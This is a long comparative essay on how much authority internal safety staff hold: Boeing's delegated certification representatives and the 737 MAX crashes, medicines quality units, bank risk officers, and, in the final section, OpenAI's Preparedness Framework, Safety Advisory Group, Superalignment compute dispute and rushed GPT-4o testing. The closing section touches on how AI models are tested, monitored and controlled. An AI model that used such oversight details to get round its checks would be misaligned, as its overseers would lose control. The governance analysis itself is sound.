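One chief executive gave BP's safety function its powers, and a later one could take them away. Aviation law in the United States and medicines law in the United States and the European Union go further, because they give some of a company's own employees legal power over whether a product is released. Managers who sell a product without the required approval break the law. But the company still hires and pays these employees and decides whether to promote them.

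Boeing employees with legal power to withhold approval did most of the certification work on the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people. Medicines manufacturers use a similar arrangement for every batch they sell, and its formal rules appear stronger.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft's design before the manufacturer can sell it in the United States. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. For more than 50 years the FAA has delegated some of this work to people in the industry. Its current scheme, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from 2005 and lets a company run a unit of its own employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. These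 employees were called *authorised representatives* during the 737 MAX's development and are now usually called unit members.

For certification, Boeing must show that a system complies with the FAA's rules, and then someone acting for the FAA must find that it does. An FAA engineer does this unless the FAA has delegated the task to a Boeing employee, who examines the tests and analysis that other Boeing employees produced and approves them or refuses. The FAA is supposed to review this delegated work according to risk before it approves the design.

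There are good practical reasons for delegation. The FAA has about 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, according to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*. The people who best understand a new system usually work for the company that designed it. The safety record under delegation was also excellent before the MAX, with one passenger death on US airlines between 2010 and 2018.

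The FAA meant to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep the new and safety-critical parts for itself. But on the 737 MAX, the share of certification tasks it delegated to Boeing rose from 28 of 87 (about a third) in 2013 to 79 of 91 (87 percent) by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the design. These figures appear in the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the result of an 18-month investigation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and some of its language is partisan or at least heated, but the task counts came from the transport department's inspector general.

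### What the representatives could and couldn't stop

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down. The original version relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. On 29 October 2018, false readings from this sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing all 157 people on board.

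The House committee found that Boeing's representatives were "impaired from acting independently of the company". In several cases they failed to pass important safety information to the FAA because no rule required them to, although some did raise the problems inside Boeing. Boeing had evidence from 2012 that some pilots might react too slowly if MCAS activated when it shouldn't, and its test pilot had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA, its customers or their pilots, because it read the regulations as not requiring it to.

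Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the MAX's certification complied with the regulations, which the committee took as evidence that the regulations were flawed. If the committee was right, even a brave and independent representative could have approved the MAX, because the job was to check compliance. Some representatives may also have missed the danger. AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* (2022), a reprinted Seattle Times article, notes that the Boeing engineers who assessed the plane's safety failed to flag the fatal flaws. NASA's shuttle engineers had likewise helped to certify the joints that later destroyed Challenger.

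The evidence that representatives felt pressure is stronger than the evidence that it changed any particular decision. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its ODA unit, and more than 520 members replied. Of the representatives who answered, 39 percent believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four-fifths of those had experienced it more than once. They cited heavy workloads, schedules and confusion from working both for the FAA and as Boeing's own experts. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress that 97 percent knew how to report undue pressure. Bloomberg noted that the survey covered people working on a range of airliners, not just the MAX.

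A representative who withholds approval also needs support from the regulator. The House committee found that senior FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts, including on the placement of the MAX's rudder cables and lightning protection for the 787. In a 2020 FAA survey, 56 percent of staff in the agency's certification service thought outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

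The representatives had no control over production speed. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, asked the head of the 737 programme to halt the line temporarily because exhausted workers were making mistakes and 38 unfinished aircraft were standing outside. Pierson later testified that he said the military would stop in such circumstances, and that the programme head replied that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. There is no evidence that the production problems contributed to either crash, but Boeing's decision to continue shows how much of its safety depended on people who had no delegated duties.

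### The safety feature that Boeing left out

The clearest dispute over money concerned *synthetic airspeed*. An aircraft normally measures its speed by comparing the pressure of air entering small tubes near its nose with that of the surrounding air. If this equipment fails, the pilots may lose track of their speed. A synthetic airspeed system gives them a backup estimate based on satellite positioning, the aircraft's angle to the air, its heading and pitch, and the last known wind. Boeing already fitted such a system to the 787.

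In February 2013, a Boeing employee raised the idea of putting synthetic airspeed on the MAX. One of the company's technical pilots replied that making it standard would probably jeopardise the programme's training goal, which was to let pilots of earlier 737s switch to the MAX without simulator training that airlines would have to pay for. A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended adding synthetic airspeed to the MAX and the previous generation of 737s at the next suitable software update. This was one of eight proposed changes to prevent pilots from losing control of Boeing aircraft.

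Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing engineer, later filed an internal complaint saying that managers had twice rejected the system because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact", HeraldNet reported. According to the complaint, Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, then rejected it a third time for the same reasons. CNN (2019) reported that Boeing would not comment on the substance of internal complaints but said it had rigorous processes for considering them.

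Keith Leverkuhn, who had run the MAX programme, told the House committee he hadn't known about the proposal until he saw it in the news. He said a detailed process governed changes to the aircraft, and some changes were not made because of schedule, cost or "functionality that wasn't required".

The training explanation is well supported, because the technical pilot wrote it down at the time. The cost explanation depends more on Ewbank's complaint and a 2020 letter to the Senate from an engineer who had argued for the system. The two explanations overlap, since an airliner that needs less training is easier to sell.

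It is much less certain that synthetic airspeed would have saved anyone. The system uses the angle sensor, so losing its airspeed estimate could have given the Lion Air crew another clue that the sensor had failed. But the Ethiopian Airlines crew correctly diagnosed the problem and still crashed.

Whatever the system's value, Boeing's representatives could not refuse approval over its absence, because the FAA approved the MAX without it. The system resembles the safer but more expensive valve in the textbook example. The approval rules also gave Boeing a reason to leave it out, because a new feature might have led the FAA to demand simulator training. Removing that reason would have required something like a different training rule, rather than more courage from a representative.

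### Changes since the crashes

In 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act to make unit members more independent. The FAA must now approve each new member individually and provide members with expert advisers. Supervisors at airliner manufacturers face civil penalties if they interfere with members' work. Tom Galantowicz, who led Boeing's unit, said every member now had a named contact at the agency, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022). Boeing also moved employees with a lot of certification work under supervisors who specialised in it.

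By Boeing's own figures, things then got better:

| Boeing's ODA unit | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived interference or undue pressure | 40.1% | 13.9% |
| Feared retaliation for reporting it | 37.1% | 24.1% |

These numbers come from Aviation Week, though the Seattle Times put the first one at 44 percent. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself, while an outside firm ran the 2022 survey and asked different questions, so the change in method may explain some of the improvement. In 2021, the FAA surveyed a sample of the unit, and 35 percent had concerns about their independence.

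Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, said that about 20 percent of employees at any large multinational typically fear retaliation for speaking up. AviationPros reports that Mike Dostert, a retired FAA safety engineer, thought it was "a terrible result" for people in this job. I think most readers would agree with Dostert, because these employees' job involves withholding approval.

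 A quarter of them fearing punishment for it matters more than the same share would in an ordinary department.

The 2020 law also required a review by an outside panel, which held more than 250 interviews and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. The panel's 2024 report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, concludes that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced but not removed opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which affect who is laid off first. Such retaliation is hard to police because a manager can move an engineer down a list without mentioning the engineer's refusal to give approval. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

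In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for hundreds of violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one of them, a unit member had determined that a 737 MAX did not comply, and a Boeing employee from outside the unit pressed the member to sign it off anyway so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Moody's once estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, so the proposed fine for all the violations was at most about a quarter of the profit on one aircraft.

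The FAA's stronger sanction was to take the work back. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Agency officials tried to return this authority to Boeing in August 2023, but the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria, according to View from the Wing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which ended the attempt.

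From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) reported that the two sets of inspections produced comparable findings about quality, and on 20 July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The test was reasonable because a MAX takes about ten days to assemble, so workers could not easily have built the aircraft more carefully for the FAA's weeks. But everyone knew during the test that the FAA was comparing results. The test also covered only whether finished aircraft matched an approved design, and the fault that caused the two crashes was in the design.

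### The quality unit and the Qualified Person

In the United States, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (21 CFR 211.22, 2019) requires every medicines manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, packaging, labels, partly made products and finished medicines. The unit also checks production records for errors and makes sure that any errors were fully investigated. It must also approve or reject medicines that other firms make for the company under contract.

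According to LabCE's training guide *Quality Control Unit*, the unit also approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect a medicine's identity, strength, quality and purity. That makes it a little like the US Navy's technical authority.

European Union law gives a named individual final approval over each batch of medicine. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a manufacturer must always have at least one *Qualified Person* available, normally someone with a degree in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or medicine and practical experience of testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation require. National authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who neglects these duties.

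### One batch, from a failed test to rejection

Suppose a factory makes a million tablets for high blood pressure. The approved specification says that the tablets must contain between 95 and 105 percent of the dose on the label, and a laboratory test finds only 92 percent. (The factory and its numbers are invented.)

1. The laboratory looks for a mistake in its own work, such as a wrong calculation or a faulty instrument. If it finds one that explains the result, it can discard the result and test again. It can't simply repeat the test until a sample passes.
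2. If the laboratory made no mistake, the quality unit investigates production. It checks how workers weighed and mixed the ingredients, and whether other batches might have the same fault.
3. The unit rejects the batch. In the EU, the Qualified Person cannot certify it.
4. Managers decide whether to destroy the tablets or, where the rules allow, to reprocess them. A reprocessed batch has to pass the tests before anyone can sell it.

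Nobody inside the company can waive the limit, which the company and the regulator settled before this batch was made. This applies even if the production manager is right that tablets with 92 percent of the dose would do patients no harm. A Qualified Person has some discretion when something unexpected happens during manufacturing, but only if the product still meets its registered specifications.

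Now suppose the cause was an old mixer, and a new one costs $2 million. The quality unit can reject every bad batch, but it has no budget for a mixer. If the factory makes 100 batches a year worth $50,000 each, and a new mixer would prevent all the failures, the case for buying it looks like this:

| Batches that fail | Yearly loss | Time for the mixer to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | $100,000 | 20 years |
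| 5 in 100 | $250,000 | 8 years |
| 20 in 100 | $1 million | 2 years |

An executive could reasonably keep the old mixer in the first case but would be foolish to do so in the last. The unit influences the decision only by making failures expensive, but it could go further and refuse to approve the mixing procedure, which would stop production until the company fixed the procedure. To refuse, it would need evidence that the process was out of control, not just that a better machine existed.

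Similarly, the unit can reject a delivery of poor ingredients, but it can't make the company pay more for a better supplier or raise the price of the tablets to cover the cost.

A shortage makes the case harder. If the failed batch were an antibiotic that hospitals could not get elsewhere, some doctors might prefer a slightly weak dose to none, but the quality unit has no authority to release the batch for that reason. Regulators sometimes allow a company to distribute an imperfect medicine under special conditions. Executives decide beforehand whether to keep spare stock, pay for a second production line or go on making an unprofitable medicine at all, and those decisions may have left patients with no alternative by the time the quality unit rejects the batch.

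### A cream that the quality unit never released

A company's own procedures can also omit this legal power. FDAnews reproduces an inspection finding about a manufacturer whose written procedure on quality responsibilities left out the quality unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had released a batch of 3 percent lidocaine cream, which numbs the skin, and had also reviewed and approved its manufacturing and quality control records.

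The finding was about who released the cream, not about a defect in it. No manager needed to overrule or pressure the quality unit, because the decision never reached it. Similarly, nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the teleconference before Challenger's launch.

An inspector can spot this kind of failure fairly easily, because the batch has a number and its release has a signature. Problems with an aircraft design are harder to find in the files. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's oversight of delegated work often turned up minor matters such as paperwork errors rather than serious safety problems.

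### Why refusing a batch is easier

Boeing's surveys don't measure how often quality units give way, so these cases can't show that the medicines system works better overall. But the two jobs differ in ways that should make it easier to refuse approval in a medicines factory.

A quality unit usually compares a result with a number set in advance. A Boeing representative judging a new design may have to decide whether an assumption is reasonable, such as how quickly a surprised pilot will react. Colleagues can dispute that judgement without asking anyone to break a rule. Checking a finished aircraft against its approved design is much more like checking a batch of medicine. A clear standard helps an employee who withholds approval win the argument, but it doesn't prevent pressure, as the case behind the proposed 2025 fine involved checking a finished aircraft.

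The cost of one refusal also differs greatly between the two industries. Rejecting the invented batch costs $50,000, and a factory that makes 100 batches a year expects to lose a few. The House committee estimated that Boeing's profit from the MAX at its peak production rate was $624 million to $780 million a month. A representative who held up the whole design could therefore delay a large amount of income, and would probably do so only once or twice in a career. Some medicines cost far more to make than these tablets, and their quality staff presumably face pressure closer to that at Boeing.

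Personal liability also gives a Qualified Person a selfish reason to refuse approval, since anyone who certifies a bad batch can lose the right to do the job. US law puts more of the risk on executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a company officer with the authority to prevent a violation of the food and drug law can be guilty of a crime without having intended it. The 2020 aviation law similarly penalises supervisors who interfere. A drawback of the European approach is that a Qualified Person faces no comparable penalty for rejecting a good batch that patients needed.

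Companies pay the employees in both systems, so the difference between the systems may come from the employees' other work. Quality staff normally work in a department separate from production, whereas many of Boeing's representatives also worked as engineers on the company's own projects. This meant that managers who wanted the aircraft delivered could affect their careers. Boeing's reorganisation moved some representatives away from those managers, but the expert panel still found that pay and furlough rankings could influence how well representatives did the FAA's work.

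## Banks: what the data say about powerful risk officers

The cases so far each come from one organisation or industry, so it is hard to separate the effect of safety staff's authority from the effects of other differences between the organisations. Researchers can compare banks more systematically. The danger at banks is financial rather than physical, and a bank can go for years without trouble and then suffer an enormous loss. Many banks employ a *chief risk officer* to control that danger across the whole business. Researchers can often find the officer's rank, pay and reporting line in public filings, and can use share prices to measure a bank's risk daily.

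The financial crisis of 2007–2008 hit all banks at about the same time. Many American banks had used short-term borrowing to invest in risky mortgages, and some lost far more than others. If powerful risk officers restrain executives and traders, the banks that had them should have done better.

### Scoring a bank's risk officer

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored 72 large American banking groups, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets in 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded:

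- whether the bank had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the bank's five best-paid executives;
- how the officer's pay, without shares and options, compared with the chief executive's;
- whether the board committee overseeing risk had an independent director with experience in banking or finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

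The index combines the six items using principal component analysis, a statistical method that chooses weights so that one score captures as much as possible of the variation between banks. The researchers therefore didn't have to decide which items mattered most. The pay item is partly guesswork, because companies must disclose the pay of only their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was among them in only about a fifth of the yearly records. The index measures the officer's standing rather than power, because no item records whether the officer could refuse a trade.

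Their main measure of danger was *tail risk*, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). The average bank's tail risk was 4.7 percent.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 had 10.6 percent lower tail risk during the crisis in 2007 and 2008, as well as fewer bad loans and higher profits. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in score went with 5.4 percent lower tail risk, or 13.2 percent lower when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself in other years. For an average bank, that would be a modest improvement, from a 4.7 percent fall on a bad day to one of about 4.4 or 4.1 percent.

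The data do not clearly show that strong risk officers kept their banks out of mortgage securities, which would be the obvious explanation. An initial analysis seemed to support it, but the relationship was no longer significant after accounting for the disproportionate share of these securities held by the very largest banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli also tested the officer's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately. In the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with a better committee, while higher profits were associated mainly with a better-paid officer. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither measure was significantly related to tail risk. The study is therefore better evidence for strong risk management overall than for a powerful officer in particular.

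### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

The same correlation could appear even if risk officers had no effect, because a cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a high rank. The opposite bias is also possible. A bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong officer to manage them, which would hide some of the officer's benefit.

Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with less capital and larger derivatives trading businesses tended to have higher scores. But banks whose shares had fallen hardest on bad days in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had lower scores than other banks over the following decade and did not raise them any faster. This suggests that lasting differences in culture affected scores more than lessons learned from losses did.

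Comparing a bank with itself over time removes the effect of a lasting culture, but not of a change in attitude. A new chief executive, for example, might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year. To deal with this, the two economists predicted each bank's score in later years from how much other banks of similar size had raised their scores between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude should not affect what its peers did several years earlier. The predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk.

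This is a reasonable test, but banks of similar size may have similar businesses and face similar rules, and either could also affect their later risk. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes cannot explain the whole relationship.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied 372 American banks from July 2007 to December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38 percent. Banks with a risk officer on the executive board did no better than other banks, and neither did banks with a risk committee.

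The risk officer's reporting line seemed to matter a great deal, though the researchers knew it for only 85 of the larger banks. The officer reported directly to the board of directors at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. After adjusting for size, capital and other differences, the researchers found that shares in the seven banks returned about 24 percentage points more than shares in the remaining 72, while shares in the six returned about 28 points less.

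Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth may neglect the warnings of a risk officer further down the hierarchy. This is plausible and resembles the Columbia investigators' complaint about safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme for their funding. But the result comes from only 13 banks. If one of the six had lost an extra 60 points for an unrelated reason, the group's average would have fallen by 10. The researchers also had no equivalent of the peer-bank test, so they could not rule out that more cautious banks had chosen to have the officer report to the board.

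The six banks whose risk officers reported to a chief executive did worse than the other 72, which is also puzzling if seniority alone makes banks safer. The study's figures imply that all six of these officers sat on the executive board, while 52 of the other banks had no risk officer on theirs. Perhaps riskier banks were more likely to appoint such an officer, or perhaps a senior officer under an ambitious chief executive does some harm.

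Having the risk officer report directly to the board also helps only if the directors want less risk. In some of the tests, banks with more independent directors or more directors from finance did worse in the crisis. Aebi and colleagues suspect that boards had pushed their banks to maximise shareholders' wealth, which encouraged risks that later turned out badly.

### How a risk officer can encourage risk

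*The Hazards of Expert Control*, by the sociologists Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), examines the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were "substantially more likely" to use the riskiest kinds, which were credit derivatives and privately negotiated options and swaps. They were no more likely to use safer, older kinds such as futures.

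The sociologists suggest two reasons. The first is how risk officers saw their job. Risk managers had gained influence during the financial troubles of the 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s. To show executives that they were still useful, they began to promise higher profits for a given amount of risk instead of less risk. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that this meant shrinking banks' margin for error, because people thought it "didn't serve shareholders".

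An invented example shows why this can look like good risk management. Suppose a bank's board will accept a loss of up to $100 million on a very bad day. The traders can estimate their exposure only roughly, so they stop at $70 million. A new risk officer brings better models and lets them go up to $95 million. The bank can now take about 36 percent more risk, and perhaps earn a similar amount more, within the board's limit. But if losses on a very bad day turn out to be a fifth higher than predicted, the bank loses $114 million, when it would have lost $84 million with the old margin.

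The other proposed reason is that appointing a risk officer made everyone else less careful. Dobbin and his coauthors call this "organizational licensing", after the psychological idea that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. Trading desk managers may have policed their own risks less because somebody senior now seemed to be doing it for them.

Both mechanisms are plausible, but the link between risk officers and derivatives doesn't prove either. A bank about to expand its derivatives business had good reason to appoint a risk officer first, and banks with large derivatives operations did tend to have stronger risk management, as Ellul and Yerramilli found. Canada is also a problem for any simple version of the theory, because many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but had much less trouble with derivatives. Pernell wondered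 whether Canadian risk officers had a different idea of their job, or whether chief executives and investors there kept them under better control.

The sociologists' findings don't directly contradict the economists'. The sociologists looked at whether a bank had a risk officer, while the economists scored how strong its risk management was. Derivatives can also protect a bank against losses, so a bank that holds more of them does not necessarily have larger falls in its share price.

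### When Congress required risk officers

Regulation after the crisis created something closer to an experiment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and the rules that followed it required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board by 2015. Those with at least $50 billion also had to have a chief risk officer. Some banks already complied, while others had to change, presumably against their preference.

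To separate the effect of requiring a risk committee from the effect of a bank's own caution, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, drew on a sample of 94 banks and compared 14 that the law required to create a committee with 38 that already had one. They measured risk by the daily volatility of the banks' shares and compared how much it changed in each group. Risk fell in both groups after the law, but it fell no further at the banks that had just created a committee. A simple before-and-after study would have missed this and made the committees look very effective.

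Volatility at banks forced to appoint a risk officer ended up higher than at banks that already had one, by an amount equal to 23 percent of the typical level. This number deserves little weight, however, because only four banks had to make the change. Banks that already had an officer or committee had also seen their risk rise more sharply during the crisis, so their risk had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer significant.

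They also compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below it, which should have been similar apart from the law, and again found no effect of a risk committee. Too few banks were near $50 billion to make the same comparison for risk officers.

The final version of the study used data up to 2018 and reached the same conclusion. In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), the researchers report running 120 versions of their tests. Risk was significantly lower in 3 percent of them, significantly higher in 14 percent, and not significantly different in the other 83 percent.

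Risk committees may still help banks that want them, despite the null result for banks that had to comply. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found no reduction in risk at banks that the law had forced to create a committee. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower tail risk, especially if its members knew more about risk, but the ordinary volatility of their shares was higher. Perhaps committees reduce risk when executives want them to, or perhaps cautious banks create committees, in which case the banks' caution may explain the lower tail risk.

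The same researchers interviewed the chairs of 14 risk committees, who said they asked management hard questions rather than merely approving its proposals. Tasks required by regulators also took up much of the committees' time and left less for such monitoring. Chairs may well overrate their committees' independence, but legal requirements could plausibly crowd out more useful work.

Having both a risk committee and a chief risk officer doesn't prevent every large loss. JPMorgan Chase had both when a flawed trading strategy cost it about $6 billion in 2012, according to Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012). That is one loss, and nobody knows how many others the committee and officer prevented.

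### From bank losses to accidents

Establishing cause and effect is at least as hard for physical accidents. An organisation that gives its safety staff real authority probably also spends more on training and maintenance, and it may have too few accidents to compare one year with the next. Bank researchers at least have a few hundred share prices per bank each year. But share prices measure losses to shareholders, who are paid for taking risks. They are a poor measure of losses to people outside the company, such as the neighbours of a refinery.

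For the same reason, a bank's risk officer can have a legitimate reason to recommend more risk. Lending and trading earn money because they are risky, and a bank that refused all risk would have no business. Engineering hazards, such as seawater entering a submarine, don't earn money, but there is still a temptation to use up safety margins. If better instruments show that a pipe is corroding more slowly than expected, a manager can reasonably delay replacing it, but the delay also removes some of the protection against measurement errors.

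In almost any organisation, other people might relax once a specialist is in charge. Admiral Bowman objected to a separate safety department at Naval Reactors for a related reason, and SUBSAFE guards against the problem by keeping its programme managers responsible for safety too.

The finding that mandatory risk officers made no difference under Dodd-Frank is least informative about the strongest kinds of authority, such as a legal veto. The law made banks create the position and a committee, but it did not let the risk officer block a trade by withholding a signature, the kind of power a Qualified Person has.

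## OpenAI: an advisory group whose advice leadership may reject

OpenAI has written rules for deciding whether a potentially dangerous AI model is safe enough to release. They give its safety staff much less formal power than a medicines manufacturer's quality unit has. An internal group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, then the chief executive, or someone the chief executive has chosen, decides.

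Safety staff at a company like OpenAI test what a new model can do, such as whether it could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers on its own. They also build safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests or using other software to monitor its actions. OpenAI's head of preparedness develops threat models, runs tests and sets risk thresholds, according to a job listing described by SiliconANGLE (2025).

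This work takes researchers away from improving the product and uses the same scarce chips that train and run the models. It also takes time, and delay can cost more than the testing itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a company expects a new model to bring in an extra $200 million a month. Holding the model back for two weeks would delay about $93 million in revenue, and the company may never recover some of it if customers go to a rival. By comparison, outside experts estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate a serious security breach in July 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

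### Appendix B

The rules are in Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. The framework deals with severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Each has two thresholds. A model that reaches the *High* threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the *Critical* threshold also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

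The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, oversees this process. Appendix B and the rest of the framework divide the decisions like this:

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Who sits on the SAG, and who chairs it? | Leadership, which appoints members for one-year terms |
| Does the framework cover a model, if this is unclear? | The SAG |
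| Has the model reached a threshold, and are its safeguards good enough? | The SAG assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, but leadership has the final say |
| Is the residual risk acceptable, and should the model go out? | Leadership |
| What resources do the safeguards get? | Leadership |
| Should the company reverse a decision? | The board of directors, where necessary |

"Leadership" here means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The SAG can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower release. It can also recommend longer-term investments. But it cannot block a release by withholding its advice, which OpenAI calls the ability to "filibuster", because leadership may decide without it.

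This power to advise is the weakest of the powers described at the start. The SAG has no budget of its own, and Appendix B doesn't entitle it to take a dispute to the board, whereas a NASA engineer's formal dissent can go up to the administrator. But the SAG makes the final decision on whether the framework covers an unclear case. That matters because shuttle managers avoided scrutiny of the foam loss in 2002 by putting it in a less serious category. Employees can also request a summary of the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information, so leadership would find it hard to reject the group's advice without other employees finding out.

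Suppose a model has reached the High threshold for biology, and the SAG finds that testers can still get past its filters. OpenAI could release the model now, release it only to vetted laboratories, or spend six weeks improving the filters. Appendix B lets leadership choose any of these options, but if OpenAI followed the Navy's submarine rules, leadership could choose only the second or third.

Releasing the model now would seem to break OpenAI's promise not to deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. But leadership also makes the final decision on what is sufficient, so it could disagree with the SAG's finding and say it had kept the promise.

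The required level of safety can also depend on competitors. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

### The board, and the planned rewrite

The board can reverse a decision, which gives directors a veto that safety staff don't have. The board has had a version of this power since OpenAI set up the SAG in December 2023, as MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported. In 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that could delay a release over safety concerns, according to the Dutch site Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie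 die AI-releases kan blokkeren*.

Under the 2025 framework, this committee can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. Directors therefore depend partly on information from the executives they are supposed to check, and they need a reason to ask for it. They would have one if the board had to be told whenever leadership rejected the SAG's advice, but Appendix B does not require this.

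In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI must write down why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, "informed by" recommendations from the SAG and, where appropriate, outside experts. Investigators can later check this written justification. But the document refers readers back to Appendix B for how the company makes deployment decisions, so it gave the SAG no new power to refuse.

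OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It had apparently not published the new version by early December, so Appendix B presumably still applies.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still refers to the SAG and the board committee. It says the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, which sounds weaker than the 2025 requirement that the group review every covered deployment. The change may reflect a wider scope, since the November document also applies to training and internal use.

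The SAG also depends on the people who test the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, the SAG could have kept all its formal powers while losing some of the staff who supplied its evidence.

### A fifth of the computing power

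In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received anything like that amount, and that leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. According to the magazine's sources, OpenAI had never made clear whether the promise meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or a small share at first with most of it at the end. Jan Leike, who led the team with chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month. He wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

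Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI broke up the team and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share of the company's computing power would have shrunk as the company added more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and grew to 1,000. The team's 20 units would have fallen from 20 percent of the total to 2 percent. Because executives still controlled the chips, the team had to keep asking for what the company had already promised it. Budget control, in the sense used earlier, would have let the team use its share without asking.

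### One week to test GPT-4o

The other early dispute was about time for testing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. In July, The Washington Post reported that some safety staff had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could meet a launch date set by its leaders. Testers fitted the work into a single week. According to the newspaper's sources, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and one source said "we basically failed at the process".

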